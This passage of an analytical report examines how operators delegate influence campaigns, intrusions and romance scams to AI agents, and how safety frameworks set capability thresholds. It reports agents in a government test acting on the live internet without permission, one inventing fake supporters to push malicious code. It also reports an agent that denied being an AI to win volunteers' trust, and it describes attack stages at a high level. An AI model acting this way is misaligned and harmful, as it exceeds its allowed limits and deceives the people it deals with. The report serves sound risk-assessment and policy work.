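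According to Sellek, the company bought 10,000 accounts for agents to control, but only about 1,000 worked, and the agents had little success boosting engagement. An American official said that the agents had created thousands of accounts themselves. If Sellek is right, people handled the first step of distribution, acquiring the accounts, and agents did the rest. Sellek had a reason to play down the results, so the poor results reported are weak evidence that such campaigns fail.

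The campaigns may have been crude because agents are bad at coordinating them, but cheap models or careless operators could also be the reason. Investigators may also have caught only the crude campaigns. Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the *Times* that agents can blend in by looking more like human users, which would make the better campaigns harder to find.

### Plans and shared memory

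Some operators use a model to plan a campaign that people then carry out. The three Iranian state institutions that Anthropic tracks as GTG-34001 are the best example. They had Claude write operating manuals, a system of personas, early-warning procedures and plans for when accounts should amplify a message. Anthropic judged that this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

One of the institutions, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, produced a nine-part plan for influencing foreign audiences, as well as plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. Its user described the role of Iranian cultural attachés as "not to be the narrator, but the director". Another institution ran a command room at a seminary in Mashhad. Its leaders also operated a "content factory" called Manjanegh, or Catapult, where dozens of activists repackaged material from the security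 services under various personas.

Here Claude drew up many of the arrangements, but people ran the operation. The timing schemes could have shaped hundreds of later posts, so one piece of advice may have mattered more than many small choices by an agent. Anthropic doesn't report whether the institutions followed the schemes, or whether the schemes worked better than plans by the institutions' own staff.

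Shared instructions, like those in the exile network's memory files, can also reduce the need for a coordinator. Anthropic found that the people producing content didn't need to coordinate with or even know each other, because they all used the same files. As a result, each of them could reveal less to a journalist.

In these cases, a model makes the decisions in advance or a file lists them. A swarm would also make new decisions as events unfold, such as moving accounts to another topic within minutes. Among influence operations, the 2025 commercial network in which Claude decided how accounts should engage with posts came closer to this. But Claude made those decisions separately for each persona, and Anthropic didn't describe an agent directing the whole network.

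### A simulated campaign

Field reports can't show how much a campaign changed opinions, because nobody observes the same population without it. Olejnik and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the *Science* article, made that comparison by building a social network of 10,000 simulated people and running it with and without a campaign. The campaign had 1,000 operator accounts and a manager, all run by the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. The manager received summaries of the campaign's progress and sent private instructions to the operators, but couldn't post.

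Each simulated person had a score from 0 to 10 on the campaign's subject, such as trust in Russia. When a person encountered a relevant post, a model rated how persuasive it was and whether it should raise or lower the score. A fixed formula then multiplied the post's persuasiveness by the person's trust in the source and several other factors, and the score changed by the result. Each repeat exposure to the same post counted for less.

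The researchers ran 13 matched pairs for each of two campaign designs. The first tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the second tried to reduce trust in public institutions. Each shift in the table is the average change with the campaign minus the average change without it.

| Aim | Shift on the 10-point scale | Exposures that changed a score | Phase with the most movement |
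|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% | Content production |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% | Content production |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% | Amplification, then content production |

All three shifts were statistically significant, but they were small for such a heavy campaign. The campaign had one operator for every ten people, equivalent to 100,000 fake accounts in a city of a million. About half the population had some recorded interaction with an operator. The simulation processed roughly 50 exposures per person in the first design and 60 in the second.

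The campaign against public institutions may have done better because the simulated people talked about its subject more. By the end, about 43% of their posts were about public institutions, compared with 3% about Russia and 1% about eating insects in the other campaign. But the researchers didn't measure these shares in the runs without a campaign, so the topic may have been popular anyway.

The experiment compares a full campaign only with no campaign. It never removes one stage while keeping the rest, so the last column isn't evidence that content matters most in one campaign and amplification in the other.

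The phases also differ in what the operators may do. Campaign posts first become public during content production, so no earlier phase could have moved opinion directly. Reconnaissance and narrative design would therefore show no effect of their own even if the campaign depended on them. Opinion may move during content production because the posts are well written, because the operators chose good targets beforehand, or because people are seeing the posts for the first time and repetition hasn't yet weakened their effect.

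The simulation can't show what the manager added either, because every campaign had one. A comparison with 1,000 operators who pursued the same aim without a manager would test orchestration directly.

Even that test would leave out most of the argument about consensus, because the formula handles one exposure at a time and none of its factors depends on how many different people seem to agree. Ten agreeing accounts count for about as much as ten separate posts of the same quality. Apparent consensus could matter only indirectly, for instance if it led simulated people to repeat the message. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world. The size of the opinion shifts would mean little without evidence from real people to support the rule that produces them.

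### Testing whether Claude can run a campaign alone

In spring 2026, Anthropic tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a multi-step influence operation without a person prompting them. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), its latest models refused nearly every task when their usual training and safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, only two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks.

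The test gave the model tools for simulated social media platforms with moderation and opponents who pushed back. In one scenario, the model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it had to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* reports that Mythos Preview met an average of 59.5% of 70 criteria in the first scenario and 42.1% in the second. Among its main weaknesses, the model still could not manage networks of personas effectively or coordinate the delivery of content without help.

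Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a later, harder version of the test, in which the model has to obtain phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts. Platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post. The model can read replies to its posts and track results over several simulated weeks, and the operator may change the campaign's objective halfway through. The test therefore covers the five stages to some extent, as well as the work of coordinating them.

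Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, which differed in number of personas, platforms and campaign length. It used versions of the models that had less training to refuse harmful requests. The table gives median scores at the highest difficulty, including those for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026).

| Model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
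|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction in a real campaign. Less than six weeks later, Mythos 5.1 scored about 90% on a test, which put it in the range Anthropic associates with running deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test can't distinguish levels of ability so close to the maximum score.

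The other reason was that Claude also played the campaign's targets. Simulated users can't show whether a campaign would build trust with real people over weeks or lastingly change their beliefs. They may also respond to the same cues that the campaign's author finds convincing, especially if both are versions of Claude.

The scores measure how well the model executed a campaign, and a well-executed campaign can still change few minds. Anthropic gives no score for a human team in the same environment. If experienced operators typically scored 20 points, delegating the campaign to Mythos 5.1 would improve its quality, but if they scored 31, delegating would lower the quality and the only gain would be cheaper labour. The published totals also don't show which stages the models handled well.

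Even so, the results weaken the argument that models are too disorganised to run a campaign. An agent that has to recover from bans and respond to a new objective can't succeed by following a fixed script. It also has many chances to fail. If it gets each decision right 95% of the time, it has a 36% chance of making 20 decisions in a row without a mistake. A human reviewer who caught half the mistakes would raise that to 60%. As agents get better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes, a reviewer adds less, and the operator loses less quality by delegating the whole campaign.

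The trained versions of all these models refused the tasks, but most of the groups in the *Times* report used open-weight models with the safeguards off. Anthropic's tests don't show how well those models would score.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

An agent may choose deception even when the operator hasn't asked for an influence operation. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with agents using several models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet without permission. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards against cyber misuse were off.

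In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer noticed the problem and refused.

This resembles a very small influence operation. The agent had one target and one aim, and it invented people who appeared to support its request. It chose this tactic itself while pursuing a different goal. An operator who delegates a whole campaign may therefore also let the model decide whether to deceive someone.

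But the case is poor evidence that such tactics work, because one careful person defeated them. It is also weak evidence of how often agents would use them elsewhere. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that the institute advised caution because its test design had encouraged the behaviour. Even under those conditions, agents took unsanctioned action in only 8% of runs.

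The attempt does show that an orchestrating agent can move between kinds of misuse. A human organisation might have hackers and propagandists in separate departments, and someone would have to coordinate them. An agent can switch between hacking and propaganda as soon as one approach stalls. This may be one of the more important effects of delegating orchestration, but we can't tell from one failed attempt how much harm it would add.

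### An experiment that would separate the stages

Researchers could learn much more by changing who makes each decision while keeping the rest of a campaign the same. A simulated platform is a good place to start, because researchers can run the same campaign there many times without deceiving anyone. The table lists the most useful comparisons.

| What changes | What stays the same | What it would measure |
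|---|---|---|
| People take back one stage from the agents | Agents make all other decisions | What delegating that stage adds when it comes last |
| Agents take over one stage from people | People make all other decisions | What delegating that stage adds when it comes first |
| A person coordinates the agents instead of a model | The agents, their tools and their number of posts | What delegating orchestration adds |
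| Agents can't share information | Their aim and number of posts | What coordination itself adds |
| Volunteers see ten messages from ten accounts or from one | The wording of the messages | Whether apparent agreement persuades people |

The experiment should replace a stage's decisions instead of deleting the stage. A campaign needs both content and distribution to have any effect, so deleting either one would reduce the effect to zero and make that stage seem responsible for the whole campaign.

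The replacement also has to be realistic. A fixed script is easy to run and repeat, but it would overstate the value of delegation if a competent person would have chosen better than the script. People can't keep up with a simulation that covers a week in an hour, so researchers could slow down a small campaign, or record human choices in common situations and reuse them.

Every version should have the same number of accounts and posts. Otherwise, a model that posts ten times as much might seem to choose better only because it posts more. Researchers could then test separately what happens when a model uses its speed to post more.

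The five stages and orchestration give six decisions that either people or agents could make, so there are 64 possible combinations. Running each 13 times, as Olejnik and colleagues did for each of their conditions, would take 832 simulated campaigns. Applying only the first two rows of the table to all six decisions, and adding an all-human and an all-agent campaign for comparison, would take 14 combinations and 182 campaigns. This would show how much each decision adds when it is delegated first or last, but would miss some effects of particular pairs of decisions.

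The last comparison in the table needs real people, but they could use a mock social network. Volunteers would first agree to take part in a study of online persuasion, and would learn afterwards which accounts were fake. If ten accounts changed their opinions no more than one account posting the same ten messages, the argument about fabricated consensus would be much weaker. If ten accounts had several times the effect of one, researchers could add that effect to the simulations.

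Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic version of its test. It might also learn something from its existing runs. The score out of 32 presumably adds up marks for different parts of a campaign, and publishing those marks separately would show which decisions the models still make badly.

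## Whether the same stages matter in hacking and fraud

Hackers and fraudsters also work in stages, and the pattern in influence operations holds only partly for them. In all three kinds of misuse, people have mostly kept the choice of important targets for themselves. But hackers have let models carry out far more of the work than influence operators have, and some scammers have started to let models talk with victims. The most likely reason is that hackers and scammers find out sooner whether the model has succeeded.

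### Fitting the five stages

An intrusion typically involves reconnaissance (studying possible victims), building tools, gaining access, concealment and theft. A scammer has to find victims, build their trust and collect their money.

| Stage | Intrusion | Scam |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Choosing and studying organisations | Finding people with money and dropping unpromising ones |
| Content generation | Building malicious tools | Writing profiles, scripts and fake websites |
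| Distribution | Getting in and moving through the network | Placing ads, sending first messages |
| Evasion | Hiding from security products and staff | Hiding from platforms, police and the victim's family |
| Adaptation | Trying another route when one fails | Changing the story when the victim hesitates |
| Outside the five | Theft, extortion and selling data | Collecting and laundering money |

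The stages match poorly in several places. The last row has no counterpart in an influence operation, which succeeds if people see or believe its message and doesn't need to get anything from them. Building trust spans several stages, because a scammer in a long conversation is writing, adapting and avoiding suspicion at the same time.

The order of the stages can also differ. Many criminal hackers scan the whole internet for weaknesses and choose their targets after gaining access, when they find out whose systems they have entered and decide which victims are worth robbing. A hacker who buys a working password may not need to build any tools.

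### How much hackers delegate

In the cases Anthropic published in 2026, some hackers only talked to Claude, while others left groups of agents to attack several victims for hours or days.

At the conversational end, hackers used Claude as an engineering assistant. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate (GTG-50014) seems to have worked largely this way. Claude helped the affiliate understand a software vendor's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk, and the affiliate stole data from thousands of the vendor's customers. Anthropic doesn't establish who made each decision in that attack.

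Other hackers chose each target themselves and had Claude carry out the attack, as in the Russian espionage operation whose agents rebuilt their own malware.

GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored group, went further in a campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, using AI for 80% to 90% of the work. If staff time were the group's only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks. But the percentage doesn't show how much of the decision-making the group delegated, because the remaining 10% to 20% could include every choice about whom to attack. According to Anthropic, this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and publicly available software reproduces much of it.

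Other ShinyHunters affiliates left their agents almost unsupervised. They gave the agents a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of victims. The agents then examined each system, wrote the necessary programs and kept going until they finished. The affiliates often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. In one case, an affiliate went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

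GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause. In spring 2026 this person attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, using a framework in which agents studied the targets and checked each other's findings. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one target, a platform for managing political campaigns.

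The hacktivist then combined stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and published a search engine that let users look up people linked to a political movement by name. This may have done more harm than the break-ins, since anyone who wanted to harass those people could use it. The hacktivist supplied the political aim, and agents did much of the work.

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that used AI to find flaws in security software, targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, though at least one of them had interned at a security company. A lead agent divided the work of studying targets among many other agents, and the group saved its progress so that the agents could resume a campaign later. Thirteen more agents collected documents on a fixed schedule without supervision.

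Those thirteen agents were among the most autonomous in any of the cases, yet they gathered mostly public material, such as military publications and policy papers. People were directly involved in the much more harmful break-ins. The group's agents studied foreign governments, while its members focused their own work on victims in China.

### What people kept

Even so, people stayed heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them, and a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

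The severity of those compromises doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. Skilled hackers may prefer to direct attacks themselves and also choose more valuable victims, in which case the choice of victim would explain the severity. Nobody has compared the same hackers attacking the same victims with and without supervision.

Anthropic's explanation is that autonomy makes attacks cheaper but leaves the possible gains from each one much the same. In the formula for expected harm, this raises the number of campaigns but not the harm from each success. For hacking, then, the main danger of delegating execution is that many more people can attack many more victims.

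### Which steps cost attackers most

If delegation mainly saves labour, it should raise risk most where attacks take the most work. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked ten security experts at Google to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, such as the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI.

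The experts estimated the days of work and any other expenses for each phase of an attack. The researchers converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

The last column of the table applies the formula for expected harm to their figures. It shows how much the number of attacks would increase if one phase became free and the attacker's budget stayed the same.

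| Phase | Average share of cost | Bottleneck in how many attacks | Extra attacks if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing tools | 35.9% | 9 | 56% |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 | 24% |
| Theft, damage or other final aim | 17.6% | 5 | 21% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 9.8% | 4 | 11% |
| Delivering the attack | 8.3% | 4 | 9% |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 6.4% | 3 | 7% |
| Installing the malware | 3.2% | 2 | 3% |

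Preparation takes up most of an attacker's budget. If tools and reconnaissance both became free, the attacker could afford 2.2 times as many attacks. Similarly, content took up half the budget in the invented influence operation, so it ranked first when delegation only saved money.

The ranking may not hold for ordinary crime, because the researchers chose attacks with exceptionally high impact. Many of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen passwords or tokens, so the affiliates probably spent much less on tools for breaking in. The averages are also sensitive to individual attacks. Leaving out the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign reduces the average cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500.

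Rodriguez and colleagues also used records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks to pick seven common types of attack, and looked for the steps in each that AI could help attackers carry out with fewer resources. They then tested the model Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges based on those steps, and it solved 11. It did best at avoiding detection and attribution, where it succeeded 40% of the time, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, where it succeeded about 6% of the time.

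Newer models have the opposite profile. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gives GPT-6 Astra an average success rate of 100% both for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and for simulated network attacks, but only 52% for evasion. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 85% on exploitation and 51% on evasion, so evasion barely improved. The two sets of challenges differ, so the levels are hard to compare, but the change in order is striking. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets.

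### Complete attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can join the steps of an attack together, which separate challenges don't show. These ranges are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack without help. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

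In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that range. It completed an average of 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version of the model did much better when the AI Security Institute later tested it.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
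| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is the hardest of these ranges. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

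The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to attack, especially if the models are still weak at evasion.

Open-weight models stop much earlier. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to about step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. The institute can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, also did far worse than frontier models on this range, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

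A model that stalls at step 11 of an attack would save an expert some labour, since the expert could take over from there, but it would be of little use to a beginner, who couldn't do the remaining 21 steps. Once a model can finish the whole attack, the beginner gains far more than the expert. Delegating a complete attack can therefore add much more risk than delegating its first third, even if every step takes the same amount of work.

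The ranges cover only the middle of a real operation. In The Last Ones, the attacker starts inside the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no ransom to collect. The results are strong evidence that hackers can delegate execution, but they provide no evidence about choosing victims or making money from them. People kept those decisions for themselves in Anthropic's cases.

### Romance scams

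The best evidence on fraud comes from scams in which someone befriends or courts a stranger for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations. Most were survivors of human trafficking who had sent the messages.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, almost entirely through text messages. The other 13% managed the operation, ran its technology, extracted the money and laundered it. Once workers had won a victim's trust, they had to hand that person over to a senior colleague.

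If every worker cost the same and models could do the text work for free, the division could afford 7.7 times as many conversations. But the senior staff would have 7.7 times as many victims to handle. If they were already busy, they would become the bottleneck, and the division would save money without robbing many more people. It could also use the extra conversations to find richer victims, which would increase the harm per success.

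Cost was still an obstacle to automation at the time of the interviews. Insiders said that trafficked workers were cheaper than access to an AI company's models. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, but mainly to translate, polish and draft messages that workers then copied into chats. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to talk to several victims at once. Nobody reported a model handling the whole trust-building stage.

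AI models' greater obedience matters less here than in the dishonesty experiments by Köbis and colleagues, because workers forced to run scams face violence if they miss their quotas and can rarely refuse. Replacing these workers with AI agents would spare some people from forced labour, but it would also leave the bosses less exposed to police raids and mean fewer survivors could describe how the scams work.

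### Can an agent earn trust?

Gressel and colleagues tested an agent on the trust-building stage. They told 22 volunteers to expect a week of WhatsApp chats with two people, but one of the two was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent waited before replying, made small typing errors and denied being an AI. The agent and the human partner both followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks.

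On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also trusted the agent more on average (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. Several were suspicious at times, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

With 22 volunteers, those percentages correspond to about ten people and four. Everyone met both partners, so the strength of the result depends on how many people obeyed both. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the agent, and 0.18 if none of them did. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may simply have found one more useful.

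The human partners had only six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers to do better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a 2025 model could keep up a false friendship for a week at least as well as briefly trained people. It provides little evidence about the first contact, because the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day.

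AI companies also have trouble noticing when this stage is delegated. A romance scam looks like friendship until someone asks for money. The researchers ran 250 simulated romance-scam conversations through three content filters. The filters flagged some conversations, but always for the wrong reason, such as misclassifying affectionate teasing as harassment. One of the same filters caught 98% of tax scams, which rely on threats.

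### Two scams from Cambodia

OpenAI divides scams into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money. In February 2026 it described two operations that very likely came from Cambodia.

The first, "Date Bait", targeted Indonesian men with social media ads for a fake dating service. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked what kind of woman the target wanted and sent him to the messaging app Telegram, where automated replies and human workers kept him talking. A worker posing as a "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write messages that pressed him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks".

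The scammers let a model handle the first conversation within limits, but they worked out themselves how much to demand from each victim at the end. Gressel's interviewees described the same division of labour. OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, though it couldn't verify the scammers' own records.

The second operation, "False Witness", targeted people who had lost money to scammers. The operators posed as law firms and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, promised to recover the losses, and demanded fees in advance. They used ChatGPT to forge documents and write ads, but most often to translate messages and make them sound like an American lawyer's. As far as OpenAI reports, people made the decisions.

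OpenAI concluded that how a scam reaches its victims plays a significant role in its success, however much AI it uses. In the Date Bait scam, targeted ads seem to have drawn much of the response. Distribution therefore matters in fraud as it does in influence operations. Scammers can buy it more easily, though, because they can spend victims' payments on more ads, while an influence operation earns nothing from the people it persuades.

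### Quick and clear signs of success

A hacker's agent can check immediately whether a stolen password works, and one successful login is usually enough to confirm it. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, broke into one AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, reusing one successful approach with small changes. The criminal's agents also retested each finding before adding it to a report, so a model's false claim of success would have done little harm to the operation.

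Hackers can improve their attacks without targeting a victim. The student-run group's agents tested attacks on copies of security products in the group's lab and revised the attacks until they worked. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. An influence operator has no comparable lab, since a simulated audience may not react as real people do.

Fraud falls between the two. A payment is unambiguous, but it may take weeks to arrive, and most targets never pay. Suppose 2% of targets pay under one script and 4% under another. A scammer would need to try each script on about 1,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard test. Date Bait may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time, so it could have run such a test within months. It also gave targets tracking links and promotional codes, which would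 show much sooner where each target had come from. OpenAI doesn't report that a model used this information to change the campaign.

In the earlier example of testing 100 messages, perfect measurement more than tripled the operator's gain. Delegating adaptation to an agent should therefore benefit operators sooner in hacking than in fraud, and sooner in fraud than in an influence operation.

Feedback is probably only one reason that hackers delegate more. AI companies have trained their models heavily on programming, which is useful for breaking into computers, and a profitable crime can pay for expensive agents. But the feedback explanation also fits differences within hacking. The agents that rebuilt their own malware had a security product's detection results to guide them, whereas an agent gets no such signal when a human defender has noticed it and is quietly watching.

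The decisions that people kept also tend to have slow or ambiguous results. A criminal may wait weeks to learn whether a victim will pay, and may never learn whether a different victim would have paid more. Choosing the wrong victim can also bring in the police. Criminals may therefore keep making these choices themselves even after models can carry out every technical step.

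## Setting capability thresholds from the evidence

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. For influence operations, the evidence supports thresholds based on whether a model can run the stages of an operation, especially distribution. Of the main voluntary frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, only Google DeepMind's has a threshold for manipulation, and that threshold concerns how well a model changes minds in conversation.

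### How a threshold works

A threshold needs a description of an ability, a test for it, and a safeguard that applies if a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can reach the "Critical" level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

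OpenAI first runs automated tests with a warning score set in advance. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses and gives it the best available tools, because an attacker might be able to do the same. A group of senior staff then reviews the results and can ask experts for deeper tests. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

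In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for hacking. Another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed its first Critical rating, for Astra (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A threshold can therefore change what a company does before the tests are conclusive, although the breach also contributed in this case.

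These hacking thresholds already describe whole operations. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* lists orchestrating a campaign and adapting to defences among its examples for the top hacking tier. An influence operator needs similar abilities, but OpenAI has no equivalent threshold for influence operations.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of the Preparedness Framework had thresholds for persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the Critical threshold, which required content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. That threshold measured persuasive output and was extremely hard to meet. Even the AI systems that out-argued champion debaters shifted opinion by only about 13 points out of 100.

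In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. The framework now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, but didn't say which ones it fails.

Influence campaigns are most likely to fall short on severity and immediacy, because they usually work slowly and few of their harms can be counted in deaths or dollars. Novelty is easier to establish. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if a particular kind of actor couldn't have achieved it before, or not at that cost, so one person running a fake newsroom from rural Bangladesh arguably qualifies.

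OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. thezvi agrees but thinks OpenAI is still responsible for its part. Fortune (2025) reported that other critics also objected to the removal.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. False information was among the five with the highest expected severity, which complicates OpenAI's position. The experts' scale included damage to democratic norms, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not, and this explains some of the disagreement.

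The survey also gives OpenAI some support. The experts gave five risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with pragmatic countermeasures, and false information was not one of them. False information is also a poor proxy for influence operations, because it can include unintentional errors. The percentages are averages of opinions and may be badly calibrated.

### Current frameworks and laws

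OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework lists influence operations and election interference under "harmful manipulation". It sets three tiers each for hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better response to that risk than testing before release.

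Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one capability level for manipulation, which the company introduced in September 2025 and still calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations as they interact with it, making severe harm more likely than it would be in a world without generative AI.

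Google DeepMind also sets an earlier alert threshold so it can respond before a model reaches the full level. Before releasing a model at the full level, the company requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of the model, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself.

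In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower levels for significant but less than severe harm. These cover weapons of mass destruction and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation. An operation that silenced a few hundred dissidents could therefore do serious damage and still fall far below the company's threshold for manipulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None covers influence operations, which Anthropic leaves to its rules for users and other policies. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework describes how it assesses and mitigates harmful manipulation. Anthropic's simulated campaign, in which Mythos 5.1 scored about 90%, is the closest test to a stage-based one, but none of the four thresholds depends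 on that score.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks they must assess. Its description of that risk includes deception and personalised targeting as well as persuasion, so it partly covers target selection. The Code leaves developers to write their own tests and set their own pass marks.

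California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An influence operation doesn't fit any of these categories, although a very large automated fraud might count as theft. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also concerns catastrophic harm and has no category for influence operations.

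| Framework or law | Treatment of manipulation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not tracked since April 2025 | Neither persuasion nor stages |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Names influence operations but sets no tiers | Neither before release; relies on monitoring |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | One exploratory level | Persuasion in conversation |
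| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No threshold | Neither, though Anthropic tests stages separately |
| EU Code of Practice | One of four systemic risks | Persuasion, deception and targeting, with no set pass mark |
| SB 53 | No category | Neither |
| RAISE Act | No category | Neither |

This may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. But its stated reasons were about hacking, monitoring and alignment, and it didn't mention persuasion.

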